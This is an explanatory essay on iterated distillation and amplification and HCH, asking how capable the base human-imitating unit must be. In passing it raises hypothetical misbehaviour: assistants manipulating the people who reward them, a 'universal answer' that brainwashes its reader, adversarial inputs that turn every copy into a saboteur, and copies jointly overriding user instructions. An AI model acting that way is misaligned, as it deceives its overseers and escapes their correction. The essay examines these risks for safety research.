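# The smallest human-imitating unit needed to start iterated distillation and amplification

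## What is iterated distillation and amplification, and where does it use an imitation of a human?

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither perform nor judge without help. A person works on a hard question with many copies of an AI assistant, and a new assistant learns to give the team's answers. The person then takes on harder questions with the new assistant. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the main ideas in 2016 blog posts. In 2018 he published them in a paper with Shlegeris and Amodei, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, and collected the posts in a forum sequence, *Iterated Amplification*. Both use the shorter name "iterated amplification". The longer name appears in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a summary that Ajeya Cotra wrote as a guest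 post and Christiano later reprinted in the sequence.

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is meant for tasks that lack a training signal. A machine-learning system needs examples to copy or scores to improve, and no single person can supply either for tasks such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Christiano and colleagues note that one could wait and observe the results, but waiting for several years of economic growth makes feedback very slow. One could also reward something easy to measure, such as the satisfaction users report, but a system that pushes hard on that measure may learn to manipulate the users. Cotra describes a trade-off between imitating people and pursuing outcomes. Imitation keeps a system within the range of known human behaviour, which lowers the risk but also limits its ability. Training a system to pursue outcomes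 removes that limit, but its designers will rarely manage to write down exactly the outcome they want. IDA keeps to imitation or similarly narrow training, and aims to gain the extra ability by using many copies of the system.

### The loop

Christiano illustrates one round with an example in which a person, H, uses only facts from the current assistant, X, to answer a question that X cannot answer alone. H asks whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and X replies that it does not know. H then asks how to quantify solubility, and X replies that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. H asks how much salt dissolves in a litre, then how much sugar, and X answers 360 grams and 2 kilograms. H compares the two figures and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

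In this step, called amplification, H answers a hard question with the help of many calls to the current assistant. In the example, H does this by decomposition, dividing the question into subquestions whose answers H can combine. The copies of the assistant could be organised in other ways, but in the literature amplification usually means decomposition.

The team of H and X is slow and expensive, so the second step, distillation, trains a faster model to do what the team does. The trainers collect many original questions paired with the team's final answers, and train X to go from question to answer in one step. X can now answer directly that sugar dissolves better, and H can use that question as a subquestion in a larger problem, such as devising a recipe for preserving fruit. In Cotra's notation, where A is the assistant, each round replaces A with Distill(Amplify(H, A)).

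Christiano and colleagues start X from random behaviour, so its first subanswers are useless. H can still answer some questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple ones that X can answer, and X learns these answers too. As this repeats, the team always stays modestly ahead of X alone. X learns the team's answers but not its method, because the training pairs don't record how H divided the question. The trained model may reach the same answer in a quite different way.

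In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), Chi Nguyen explains that amplification raises a system's ability by some amount *a*, while distillation lowers it by some amount *d* because the fast copy is imperfect. A round is therefore worth running only if *a* is greater than *d*.

Cotra compares the scheme with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned without human games. Its neural network proposes moves, a search that runs the network many times finds better ones, and the network then learns to predict what the search will choose. Go's rules determine who won, but IDA has no external score. What counts as a good answer is only implicit in how H chooses subquestions and combines the subanswers. A mistaken or careless H, or a poor imitation of H, therefore affects the goal that X learns as well as its skill.

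### HCH, the limit of the loop

Christiano had already described where such a process would end up if nothing went wrong. In his post *Humans Consulting HCH*, first published on 29 January 2016 and reposted in the 2018 sequence, he imagines a man called Hugh with a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans consulting HCH". Despite its many problems, Christiano offered it as the best precise specification he knew of a human's "enlightened judgment".

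The link to IDA is short enough to write out. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which H answers a question with access to a model M. Training by imitation pulls M towards Amp(M). But Amp(M) changes whenever M does, so the process can come to rest only where the two agree:

M = Amp(M)

A model with this property answers as H would with access to that same model, which is the definition of HCH. Such a model is called a fixed point. One can also build up to it from a model that returns nothing. After one perfect round the model answers as H does alone, after two it answers as H does with assistants who each answer like H alone, and after *n* rounds it answers as a tree of people *n* levels deep would. According to Hubinger, a perfect round would require a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, with unlimited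 data, model size and training time. Real training can at best move toward this.

The trees grow fast. If H consults two assistants each time, the model after *n* rounds imitates 2ⁿ − 1 people, according to a commenter on Cotra's summary. In a case that cousin_it raised in a comment on Christiano's post, with ten consultations per person and ten levels, the tree holds about 1.1 billion copies of H. If each copy thought for a day, a single question would take about three million years of work, which is too much for anyone to run. The idea is practical only because the model is distilled after every round, so each new level takes one person's time plus some calls to a fast model.

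The equation above may have more than one solution. Suppose that H passes every question on unchanged and repeats whatever answer comes back. Then every model satisfies M = Amp(M), and amplification improves none of them. Readers of Christiano's post raised this problem, and the commenter Vaniver described a policy that avoids it. Under this policy, H answers whatever he can, divides only the questions that are too complicated, and perhaps passes along a count of how many times the question has been divided. If every chain of questions ends, the answers at the bottom determine those above them, so there is only one solution.

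The commenter cousin_it raised a more troubling case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader into giving the same answer. Suppose M replies to every question with this text. H consults M, reads the text and returns it as his own answer. M and Amp(M) then agree perfectly, so training by imitation has no error to correct. Christiano accepted that HCH has a whole class of solutions when the chains of questions need not end. He said that ruling out a bad one takes work, because he would not count on a method to find the good one by luck. For the related danger that an assistant manipulates the person who rewards it, he has suggested that H sometimes work without the assistant, or with an older version of it.

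HCH is also a family of trees. Rafael Harth, in another comment on Christiano's post, gave it two parameters: *h*, the human whom the tree copies, and *t*, the time each copy may think, not counting time spent waiting for its assistants. Each period of length *t*, perhaps an hour or a day, is an episode, and a fresh copy begins the next one. Harth thought it unclear whether any human exists for whom a tree of one-hour copies would reach superintelligent performance. The developers have some choice of *h*, though. Hubinger points out that the scheme only requires the sort of person whose answers they would actually collect to be good at breaking down problems, not an arbitrary, untrained person.

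A tree also needs rules about what its copies may do. Alex Zhu, in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), distinguishes weak HCH, where copies only ask and answer questions, from strong HCH, where they can also exchange messages and use a shared external memory. He warns that Christiano had come to use "HCH" for the strong version, while most readers thought of the weak one.

### HCH built on a predictor

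No machine reproduces Hugh perfectly, so Christiano also defined versions that one could build. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. P's best guess replaces the perfect copy of Hugh at every level.

Christiano observed that HCHᴾ cannot be more capable than P. Every answer the system gives is a prediction by P, and as the assistance improves, P has to predict what an increasingly well-informed human would say. Once P can no longer do this, further rounds add nothing. He did not know whether HCHᴾ would even be as capable as P, and his intuition was that it probably would not. He was more hopeful about a variant in which a reinforcement learner maximises the human's evaluation of its answers instead of predicting the human's answers.

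This ceiling applies to P as a learning algorithm, at its best and with continued training. The case is different if the developers train a model once on a person's unaided answers, freeze it, and then run many copies together. Such a group may well solve problems that one call to the model cannot, as a firm does work that no employee could do alone, but it needs more computation for every question.

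HCHᴾ also differs from P's prediction of HCH, as an example in *Predicting HCH using expert advice* shows. Suppose a person would answer 0 to question *a* and 1 to question *b*, or the reverse, and the predictor cannot tell which. It rightly gives each answer a probability of one half, and it can work out that the two answers must add up to 1. But if one asks the imitation both questions separately and adds the results, the sum is 0 a quarter of the time and 2 another quarter. The sum is therefore wrong half the time, even though each prediction was as good as the evidence allowed. Similarly, an imitation of Bob, asked twice for his favourite colour, may name two different colours.

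A tree built from imperfect predictions is therefore better thought of as a collaboration among clones of one person with slightly different personalities, each sampled separately from the predictor's probability distribution over what that person is like. The post abandons the goal of predicting the real tree but describes the clones as useful in their own right, and reports that Christiano took the same view. That seems reasonable for questions that any sensible clone could answer, but less so when the work depends on one clone knowing what another will assume.

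### Three different starting points

People discussing IDA often ask how capable the starting point has to be, but "starting point" can refer to any of three things. The training procedure of Christiano and colleagues includes all three, each with its own symbol.

H is the real human expert, who divides questions into subquestions and combines the answers. H is present before any training and stays the same person in every round, although the help available to H improves.

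H′ is a model that imitates H. Because expert time is expensive, the trainers record the question, each subquestion and subanswer in order, and the final answer as H works, then train H′ to predict H's part of the record. H′ then takes H's place in producing most of the training data for the assistant. H′ only has to learn how to divide questions and combine subanswers, not how to solve the whole task, so according to the paper it should need far less data than the task itself would. It needs continual updating because, as X changes, H′ has to predict how H would respond to kinds of subanswers that H has not seen before. In later sections, an imitator used as the base unit, the smallest component from which the scheme is built, has the same role as H′.

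X, the assistant, starts out random and learns from pairs of questions and final answers. Cotra's summary has caused some confusion about the starting point because its worked example begins with an assistant A[0] that has already reached nearly human-level ability by imitating H, while its pseudocode begins with a random one. A commenter reconciled the two procedures by explaining that H ignores a useless assistant, so the first round trains the assistant on H's unaided work. A second commenter called the near-human claim misleading and cited a discussion in which Christiano said he would probably correct it. According to the 2018 paper, the first trained assistant can give only simple answers.

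So IDA can start with a random assistant X, but it needs a competent H. X does no harm in the first round because a competent person is working with it. If H′ replaces that person, H′ must supply the competence.

The role of H doesn't have to be filled by a human or an imitation of one. In the 2018 experiments, H was a hand-coded algorithm, and OpenAI, where Christiano then worked, said in its announcement that it had not yet used a human as the training signal. In Zhu's FAQ, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, the process starts from a restricted question-answering system, trained on something like all of Wikipedia and given only a short time to reflect on each question. Zhu therefore advises readers to picture this kind of assistant, rather than a person, inside the boxes of HCH.

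## What must the smallest unit be able to do before amplification can start?

IDA requires H, or an imitator in H's place, to do several different jobs. Commenting on Christiano's post on HCH, Vaniver gave an example that shows almost all of them. In it, Hugh must prove or disprove a mathematical conjecture, and he can consult copies of himself.

1. Hugh must tell a question he can answer from one he must divide. He reads the conjecture and sees that he can't prove it as it stands.
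2. He must divide the hard question into smaller ones. He could prove the conjecture if he had three intermediate results, lemmas A, B and C, so he gives each lemma to a copy. The copy working on A is stuck too, and divides it into Aa, Ab and Ac.
3. Some copy must answer the smallest questions. The one who receives Aa sees how to prove it and writes out the proof.
4. The copy working on A must combine what comes back, which may be a mixture of proofs, disproofs and undecided cases. It either settles A or asks something new.
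5. A copy that gets nowhere must report failure. If no proof of Ab turns up, the copy above needs to know this so that it can try another route.
6. Every copy must stay cooperative inside a large organisation of copies. Vaniver's example takes this for granted, but a persuasive false proof of Aa would spoil the answer to A and to the conjecture above it.

These jobs require Hugh to judge his own limits, but not to prove the conjecture alone. If he is overconfident, he answers questions he should have divided, and his errors spread up the tree. If he is too timid, he makes the tree larger for no benefit by dividing questions he could have answered. Even if he judges well, the tree is wasteful because, as Vaniver noted, he may prove the same lemma thousands of times in separate branches without knowing it.

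### How the recursion ends

Vaniver was replying to another commenter, Richard Kennaway, who had asked how the recursion ends if every copy of Hugh does what Hugh does. Suppose it stops at the *n*th copy, who answers without help. Kennaway asked how that copy differs from the one above it, and whether it knows that it is the *n*th.

In Vaniver's conjecture example, the copies are identical but receive different questions. Hugh divides the conjecture but answers lemma Aa because it is easier, and he doesn't need to know his place in the tree. Kennaway then stated the condition more exactly, saying that Hugh must never consult the machine as a first resort. He may ask it only questions that are "smaller" than his own in some well-ordered sense, so no chain of ever-smaller questions goes on forever, and he must do the rest himself.

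Kennaway still doubted that this gained anything, arguing that the machine helps only if it simulates Hugh faster than Hugh thinks, and that even then it just gives the answer Hugh would have reached alone. The second point is roughly true if Hugh has unlimited time, patience and paper, but no real person does. Distillation is meant to supply the speed that Kennaway asked for.

The harder problem is to say what makes one question smaller than another. Christiano, in *Universality and security amplification*, tried to define this. Imagine a process that produces questions at random. Half the time, it first draws some other question and then picks one of the subquestions that would come up in answering it. If μ(Q) is the probability that the process produces question Q, then the complexity of Q is

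k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

so that rarer questions count as more complex. Take the subquestion "when did this event happen?" It comes up when someone asks whether the event was a cause of the Great Depression, and also when someone asks whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Many parent questions lead to it, and each of them adds to its probability. If every question has N subquestions, the probability of a subquestion is at least 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all its possible parents. It is therefore simpler than its actual parent as long as that parent accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the combined total. With sixteen subquestions per question, the limit is 1/32, so each subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about the question it came from.

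Christiano was sure this was not the right definition and expected a better one to follow. It still suggests a practical rule for the unit, which is that a reader should not be able to guess the original question from a good subquestion. If Hugh copies the whole history of his problem into every request, the requests never become simpler and the recursion may not end.

### Staying cooperative

Hugh can't divide questions forever. Christiano calls questions that are too simple to divide "foundational" and writes k⁰ for their complexity. If a unit behaves badly on these questions, Hugh can't fix the problem by dividing them further.

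Christiano's term for good behaviour is "corrigible", which means being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. A copy may misbehave by chance, perhaps one day in a million, but a large group can outvote it. Some inputs, however, might make every copy misbehave. If a clever argument persuades Hugh to sabotage the project, ten copies who read it will all become saboteurs, so voting won't help. Christiano calls such an input an attack, and hopes that the simplest attack is more complex than the foundational questions. The group could then break any dangerous input into pieces too simple to do harm.

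He suggested testing this directly. A person who writes a new question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people produce about two million. People looking for attacks should also find them perhaps ten to a thousand times more often than random sampling would. He therefore thought such a test could check whether 100 million random questions contain an attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and he expected they would not. He felt unsafe about 10³⁰ questions and did not know where between those two figures attacks would start to appear.

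Even if each copy behaves well, the system they form may not. Suppose one copy answers "what does the user want?" and another works out which behaviour best serves the values in that answer. Each task is innocent, but together they create a system that pursues its own estimate of the user's values instead of taking instructions from the user. Christiano concludes that the person has to understand which kinds of optimisation cause this, and avoid them. He thought an existing human might manage it by being paranoid, but he was relying mainly on future progress in theory. This makes the sixth job the most demanding on the list, because it takes more than ordinary good sense.

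### Reachability, obstructions and the limit policy

A further question is how far amplification can take a unit that does these jobs. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019; first posted in October 2016) defines terms for this question. A policy is a rule that gives an output for every input. The amplification of a policy A, written A⁺, is whatever a person can produce within a time limit with the help of A and any other tools. In Christiano's example, A takes one second and the person has a day. A ⪰ B means that we are at least as happy with A as with B in any situation we expect to meet. 𝒜 is the set of policies that developers can run efficiently, such as all those that fit in a ten-layer neural network.

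A policy C is reachable from A if either of two conditions holds:

- A⁺ ⪰ C, or
- some policy B in 𝒜 is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

The intermediate policies correspond to the distilled models of IDA, which run fast but are no better than the amplified policy before them.

Christiano starts the chain at the empty policy, ∅, which never outputs anything. Its amplification, ∅⁺, is what H can do alone in the time allowed. The ideal procedure would make every policy in 𝒜 reachable from ∅. Everything later policies can do must therefore come from H, H's tools and the way the procedure combines them.

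In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explained why having a weak policy to start from helps so little. If people could efficiently improve any weak policy, they could start from a neural network with random weights and solve the whole problem by repeating the improvement. He thought a starting policy would help more if it were already strong and cooperative, such as a human who sees short inputs for a short time. He placed most of his hope in the large amount of time and computing power allowed.

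An obstruction is a boundary that amplification can't cross. Formally, it divides 𝒜 into a weaker part 𝓛 and a stronger part 𝓗, such that no policy in 𝓛 can be amplified into one at least as good as any policy in 𝓗. One can also describe an obstruction by a number, such as the length of the longest proof a policy can follow, if amplification can't always push that number past some threshold. If a policy is unreachable, some obstruction explains why. Christiano wanted research to produce a procedure that reaches many policies, paired with an obstruction showing that it can reach no more.

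Readers found weaknesses in these definitions. Shah pointed out that two policies may be impossible to rank, such as when one is better at chess and the other at translation. Christiano's informal summary requires each policy in the chain to be "no better than" the amplification of the one before, which would allow a policy that can't be ranked against that amplification. The chain needs the stronger condition that each amplification is at least as good as the next policy. Chris Leong raised the more practical objection that a worse policy may amplify better than a better one. The route to a strong policy may therefore pass through a deliberately bad choice, and nobody has a method for finding it. Calling a policy reachable means only that a route to it exists, not that training will follow that route.

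Christiano also considered amplifying forever. One can write every policy in the sequence ∅⁺, ∅⁺⁺ and so on as a computation that calls only on H, as with the growing trees that lead to HCH. Under some technical assumptions, the sequence converges to a limit policy, Ω, which closely resembles HCH. Ω is uncomputable, but its description is short. If Ω can't do something, no amount of amplification from ∅ will produce a policy that can.

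Researchers can also try a version of the test on people. An amplification procedure is also a plan for organising many copies of H, so if nobody can think of a way for copies of H, each working for a day, to complete a task, then nobody has an amplification procedure for that task. Christiano therefore recommended experiments in which the weak policy is a human who thinks for an hour. He thought the most interesting obstacle would be a concept slightly too complicated for any one copy to understand.

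### A brain that encodes a random function

In an appendix, Christiano gives an obstruction simple enough to prove. Suppose his brain encodes a function *f* that takes any string of zeros and ones and returns a zero or one, with the values chosen at random. The only way to learn a value is to read him the string, one bit per second, and then ask. Let the amplification procedure last *N* seconds, so *N* is 86,400 if it lasts a day.

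Now let 𝓛 be the set of policies that one could carry out with a table of *f* for all strings of up to N bits. Amplifying a policy A in 𝓛 uses only A and Christiano. The table covers A by definition, and it covers Christiano's contribution because at most N bits can be read to him in N seconds. The amplified policy is therefore also in 𝓛. But the table contains no information about strings of N + 1 bits, because the values of *f* are random and independent. A policy with access to the value of *f* for even one of these longer strings may lie in 𝒜, but no chain of amplifications starting in 𝓛 will reach it.

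Adding more copies doesn't help. If one copy hears the first half of a long string and another hears the second half, they report two values of *f* that are unrelated to the value for the whole string. The short-lived copy lacks access to something in its own brain that only a longer input can draw out. The difficulty isn't a lack of intelligence, since Christiano could answer the longer question if he stayed for one more second.

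How much this matters depends on what *f* contains. If the bits are arbitrary, any others would work as well. If they encode facts about what Christiano values, he thinks losing them is tolerable, because an assistant can know that people want to avoid terrible outcomes, stay in control and not fall behind competitors, and it can learn the rest later. A commenter, Дмитрий Зеленский, was less sure, since a fast system with a crude idea of "terrible" might do great damage before anyone corrected it. The worst case is that *f* encodes how to act effectively, for example how to make accurate predictions. A system without *f* may then lose to a competitor that has it, so its developers would feel pressure to abandon the safer method.

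People have some skills that, like a random function, they can't divide into steps. *Universality and security amplification* borrows an example from the researcher Wei Dai. Someone who has seen many English phrases with their French translations may translate well without being able to say how. They can only translate a sentence as a whole. Christiano proposes to divide the task anyway and accept worse translations. After enough rounds, the system may know no French and have to rely on a dictionary. This in effect replaces the original person with an "impoverished overseer", who can answer only something like the billion most common questions.

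### The universality threshold

The impoverished overseer is one candidate for the smallest unit, but its suitability depends on whether enough copies of it could still reason about anything. Christiano conjectures that there is a universality threshold, a level of ability above which a unit can carry out any reasoning, given enough copies and time. According to Alex Zhu's FAQ, Christiano thinks that chimpanzees fall below this threshold and that most humans who exceed some level of intelligence are past it.

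The FAQ argues that difficult insights are chains of easier ones, so time can substitute for talent. It claims that a person with an IQ of 120 who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem after two billion years of reflection, a figure it gets by multiplying 2,000 years by a hundred three times. Two billion years is about 730 billion days. If each person in a tree consults ten others, thirteen levels contain more than a trillion copies, which is enough if each works for a day. So the amount of time required is no great obstacle to HCH. But this calculation assumes that a long course of thought can be split into separate days, whereas the person in the FAQ remembers the previous days.

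Christiano infers that if the impoverished overseer is universal, the answers to all sufficiently simple questions form a "core" for reasoning. One could write a person's answers into a giant lookup table and produce behaviour of any sophistication by consulting it often enough. The smallest unit would then be a fixed list of answers. If humans are universal at all, some such table must exist, because one could include every question a person can put into words in a lifetime. Finding a small one would take a much better understanding of intelligence. If amplification works well, Christiano gave even odds on whether it would use an explicit core that people understand or a messy one learned from humans.

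The unit's size also matters for safety. Christiano thought one could search a list of 100 million random questions for attacks, and a table for the billion most common questions is only ten times as long. The comparison is rough because the two sets are different, but it suggests that a unit of about this size might be small enough to inspect. Nobody has shown that such a unit would be universal.

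### Is it enough to be able to simulate any computer?

Zhu's FAQ describes a universal reasoner as one that can implement any Turing machine by reflection. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines can simulate all others. If human thought is a computation, a unit that can simulate any Turing machine can in principle reproduce any human thought.

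This kind of universality is a very weak requirement. A commenter on *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment* pointed out that computers with a single instruction meet it, and so does Rule 110, a row of cells in which each cell changes according to itself and its two neighbours. The commenter thought it plausible that cognition is similar, so that a very minimal system could already be general. A clerk who can look up a rule, change one symbol and move along an unlimited paper tape would also meet the requirement.

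Such a clerk is no use as H, because in IDA nobody gives H the program. The clerk can follow any program he is given, including one for managing a country's finances, but he can't write that program or tell a good one from a bad one.

In the most elaborate scheme in Christiano's *Capability amplification*, every copy can use a large external memory and order the computer to run a program on it. The whole system can therefore simulate any Turing machine before the copies contribute anything. If that were enough to start amplification, any unit that could press the right keys would do, including one much less capable than a chimpanzee.

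A unit may also be too slow. Each round of IDA has to produce a gain within its time limit, and a unit that would succeed after two billion years may show no gain on the first day. The random function sets another limit, because no amount of computation can recover information that never entered the system. So a unit that can simulate any Turing machine can't necessarily be usefully amplified. The scheme does need some Turing-universal system if it is to carry out every kind of reasoning, but an ordinary computer can be that system, and the unit contributes something other than universality.

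### Ascription universality

Christiano later proposed a stricter standard. His post *Towards formalizing universality* asks whether a question-answering system A, such as a large tree of humans, understands everything that another computation C could be said to know. He calls this ascription universality, because it depends on the beliefs that an observer can reasonably ascribe to C. For instance, an observer may conclude from a chess program's moves that the program "believes" black will win a certain line of play.

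To compare two sets of beliefs, Christiano takes the position of an observer with expectations 𝔼. Let 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² be the expectations of two other reasoners. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of expectations,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

The observer still trusts 𝔼¹ after learning what both reasoners think. If 𝔼¹ puts a quantity at 10 and 𝔼² puts it at 20, the observer expects about 10, because 𝔼¹ has already taken into account whatever was useful in 𝔼². A system A is ascription universal if its stated beliefs dominate, in this sense, every set of beliefs one can reasonably ascribe to C, whatever C is. No fixed system could do this, so A may grow with C. Christiano wants A to be only slightly more powerful than C, much as a universal Turing machine runs any other machine with a modest slowdown.

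The clerk with the tape fails this standard. Suppose C searches through many simple programs, keeps one that labels old photographs correctly, and runs it on a new photograph. The clerk can run the same program and get the same label without learning anything about the picture. The team A has to understand whatever pattern the program uses, for example, that a particular curve usually belongs to a dog.

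Christiano sketches how HCH might do this in an easy case. Suppose the program that C finds makes short deductions from a few assumptions, such as that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he lies. The humans in the tree can follow the deductions, calculate how well the assumptions explain the past data, and use the ordinary rules of probability to raise their confidence in those assumptions. They can then draw the same conclusions as the program. Each step is small, but the unit must do much more than follow rules, because it has to know what evidence is and how to weigh it.

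The standard places conflicting demands on the unit. Christiano doesn't expect HCH to be universal if its humans can receive any input, because strange and complex inputs are likely to make them behave badly. He would restrict them to a set of inputs small enough for them to behave sensibly but rich enough for universality. But this restriction removes knowledge that a person can use only when given large inputs, as in the translation example. An observer who has that knowledge will no longer trust the system on everything, so the system no longer strictly meets the definition of universality. One could judge it from the position of an observer who lacks the knowledge, but somebody must then decide whether that position is good enough. Christiano called the definition preliminary and hoped for a better one that did not depend on the observer.

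### Must the first assistant be human-level?

If the unit needs judgement, a grasp of evidence and some understanding of optimisation, it may seem that the first trained model has to be nearly a person. The commenter cousin_it argued this under Zhu's FAQ, saying that the first assistants require something close to uploading, which means creating a running software copy of a particular person's mind. But anyone who could do that would hardly need the rest of IDA, because a trusted team of uploads running at high speed could stop other AIs from appearing and work out what to do next.

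Christiano replied that IDA needs only a model trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps combined with imitation, rather than anything like uploading. Such training was already possible at the time. He did not require the first assistant to be human-level, and expected it to be superhuman in some respects and subhuman in others, like existing AI systems. cousin_it replied by quoting Ajeya Cotra's summary of IDA, in which the distilled assistant behaves as H would have behaved. Christiano called that wording sloppy and said that H is a rough upper bound on the first assistant's intelligence. He conceded that IDA would never get started if only an exact imitation could keep the assistant aligned with H.

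Cousin_it then turned from skill to values, arguing that human values are so complicated that an assistant would have to be human-like to preserve everything important about them. Christiano answered that the assistant should try to help H get what H wants, and can represent most of those values only indirectly, as "what the operator wants". This suggested a bottleneck to cousin_it, because every question about values would go to a single living human. Zhu's FAQ offers a partial answer. Assistants are supposed to settle the questions they are confident about and pass only the doubtful ones upward. That works if they know when to be doubtful, which is the first job on the list.

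Christiano has the stronger argument as long as a real person does H's part. The person decides what to divide, notices when a subanswer is nonsense, ends the recursion and admits failure, so the first model can be weak at all of these. It only has to answer some simple questions correctly and avoid misleading the person about the rest. According to Christiano and colleagues, the person can hand over more of the work as the model improves, eventually even the choice of subquestions.

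An imitator in the person's place must do all of these jobs. In the 2018 experiments, training a model directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while the imitator of H needed only tens of thousands to learn how to divide the questions and combine the results. The smaller number is encouraging, but H was hand-coded and always divided its questions correctly. Christiano and colleagues say that the results give no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn their messy ways of doing so. They expected realistic tasks to need far more examples, and perhaps a high-quality language model to act as H.

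## Why might a single imitator be insufficient?

Suppose developers have an imitator that can do all six jobs in H's place. Whether one is enough depends on whether "one" means one call to the imitator, one trained model, one imitated person or one round of amplification.

### One call

A perfect imitator gives the answer that the person it imitates would have given. If it imitates what Hugh would write after an hour of thinking, a call may take only a second, but the answer is no better than Hugh's own. If Hugh can't prove a conjecture in an hour, one call to his imitator won't prove it either.

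In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do and then does it. A perfect copycat never does anything the user wouldn't do, but the user may be bad at the task. For example, robots already make movements that a person steering them by hand would find very difficult. Christiano suggests copying a person who has help from an AI. One AI learns basic movements, the person combines them into a longer task, and a second AI learns from the result. The second AI can outperform the unaided person because it copies the person and the first AI working together, as in IDA.

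To outdo Hugh, the system needs to call the imitator many times. It can give the copies different questions, so that together they do more than Hugh could in the same time. It can also give several copies the same question, so that they catch each other's mistakes. How much this repetition helps depends on how correlated their mistakes are, and it is useless if every copy makes the same one.

### One trained model

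The many calls can all go to the same trained model. But in their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained two models at the same time, the imitator H′ and the assistant X. H′ learned from records of H's work while also answering new questions with X's help, and X learned from those answers.

One of the five tasks is to find where a given item ends up after *k* rounds of a permutation, a fixed way of shuffling 64 items. H can look up the effect of one shuffle, and halves any larger number. To follow an item through 13 shuffles, H asks X where it lands after six, asks X where an item in that position lands after six more, and looks up the last shuffle. H can work out two or three shuffles by looking up each one, so X learns those first. H can then use X to answer questions about four to seven shuffles, which X learns next, and so on up to 63.

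The other tasks work in a similar way:

| Task | Question | How H divides it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item land after *k* shuffles? | Ask about half the shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined by a chain of up to 64 assignments? | Look up its definition, then ask for the values of the variables in it | 6,000 |
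| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains this one? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network of one-way links? | Ask for the first point on the path, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all binary strings that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

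X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a network that trained on the correct answers, although X trained only on the answers its own team produced. Generating those answers about doubled the computation per question.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the networks were trained from scratch on artificial symbols with a hand-coded H. They show that the loop can run stably without an outside source of correct answers.

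Separating H′ from X saves the expert's time, but a single network could in principle learn both jobs if each request were labeled with the job to do. One model can therefore be enough, but its training has to continue. If developers stop training X once it can follow two or three shuffles, H′ can use it to follow seven. For 63 shuffles, they would have to train X further or run a tree of calls for every question.

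X also has to train on both the questions that users care about and every kind of subquestion that H may ask. In the experiments, the researchers could choose a mixture that covered both. For real tasks, according to Christiano and colleagues, a designer would have to construct this mixture, which would also determine how X divides its limited capacity among the questions.

In the training curves for the permutation task, X was always less accurate than the team it copied. At each depth, the team was slightly less accurate than X was one level below, because a correct answer depended on several correct subanswers. H could catch some mistakes, but only those visible to H. In the shortest-path task, for instance, H checked whether the point X suggested was next to the starting point, and returned a question mark if it wasn't.

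### One imitated person

Small losses of accuracy add up in a large tree. Suppose that each copy of Hugh asks ten subquestions and that the tree has four levels. It then contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 copies. Suppose also that each copy has a 1% chance of making a mistake, independently of the others, and that a single mistake anywhere spoils the final answer. The chance of a correct final answer is

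0.99¹¹¹¹ ≈ 0.000014

or about 0.0014%. Each copy is right 99 times in 100, yet the tree is almost always wrong.

Voting helps a great deal. Put three copies of Hugh at each position in the tree, give them the same subanswers, and pass on the answer that at least two of them reach. A position now fails only if two or more copies make a mistake, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

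The chance that all 1,111 positions succeed rises to about 72%. With five copies at each position it is about 99%, but this takes 5,555 calls instead of 1,111. The voting must happen at every position, though. Running the whole tree three times and voting only on the final answers doesn't help, because each of those answers is almost certainly wrong.

The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that every mistake matters. In Christiano's example about salt and sugar, H would still conclude that sugar dissolves better even if X's figure for salt were off by 50 grams. But it is too optimistic in assuming that the copies' mistakes are independent. If Hugh has a few fixed misconceptions that make every copy give the same wrong answer to 0.1% of questions, the chance that the tree meets none of these questions is 0.999¹¹¹¹, or about 33%. Voting can't raise the success rate above that, because the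 copies all vote for the same wrong answer. To allow 99% success, Hugh's misconceptions would have to affect fewer than about one question in 110,000.

In 2016 Christiano coined the term "reliability amplification" for the problem of building a group that fails less often than its members. He saw it as the counterpart of capability amplification, which makes a group more able but less reliable. A majority vote doesn't always work, because many questions have more than one acceptable answer. Three copies of Hugh may write three different good plans for a transit system, and none will have a majority.

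He proposed that three copies discuss the question. Each then suggests an answer and votes for every suggestion it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. Suppose each copy has a small chance ε of being bad, meaning it may sabotage the work. The chance that exactly one is bad is about 3ε, and the chance that two or more are bad is about 3ε², which is small enough to ignore. If the two good copies can't tell which suggestion to distrust, the system picks the bad one a third of the time, so the group fails with probability ε, the same as a single copy. If they vote down the bad suggestion half the time, the probability falls to ε/2. Repeating the procedure with groups in place of single copies could lower it further.

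The scheme therefore relies on the copies recognising good work. In a case Christiano describes, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks an answer at random. If the copies with good answers don't recognise one another's answers as good, no procedure can bring the chance of a bad result below 1%. The unit has to be able to judge answers it wouldn't have produced.

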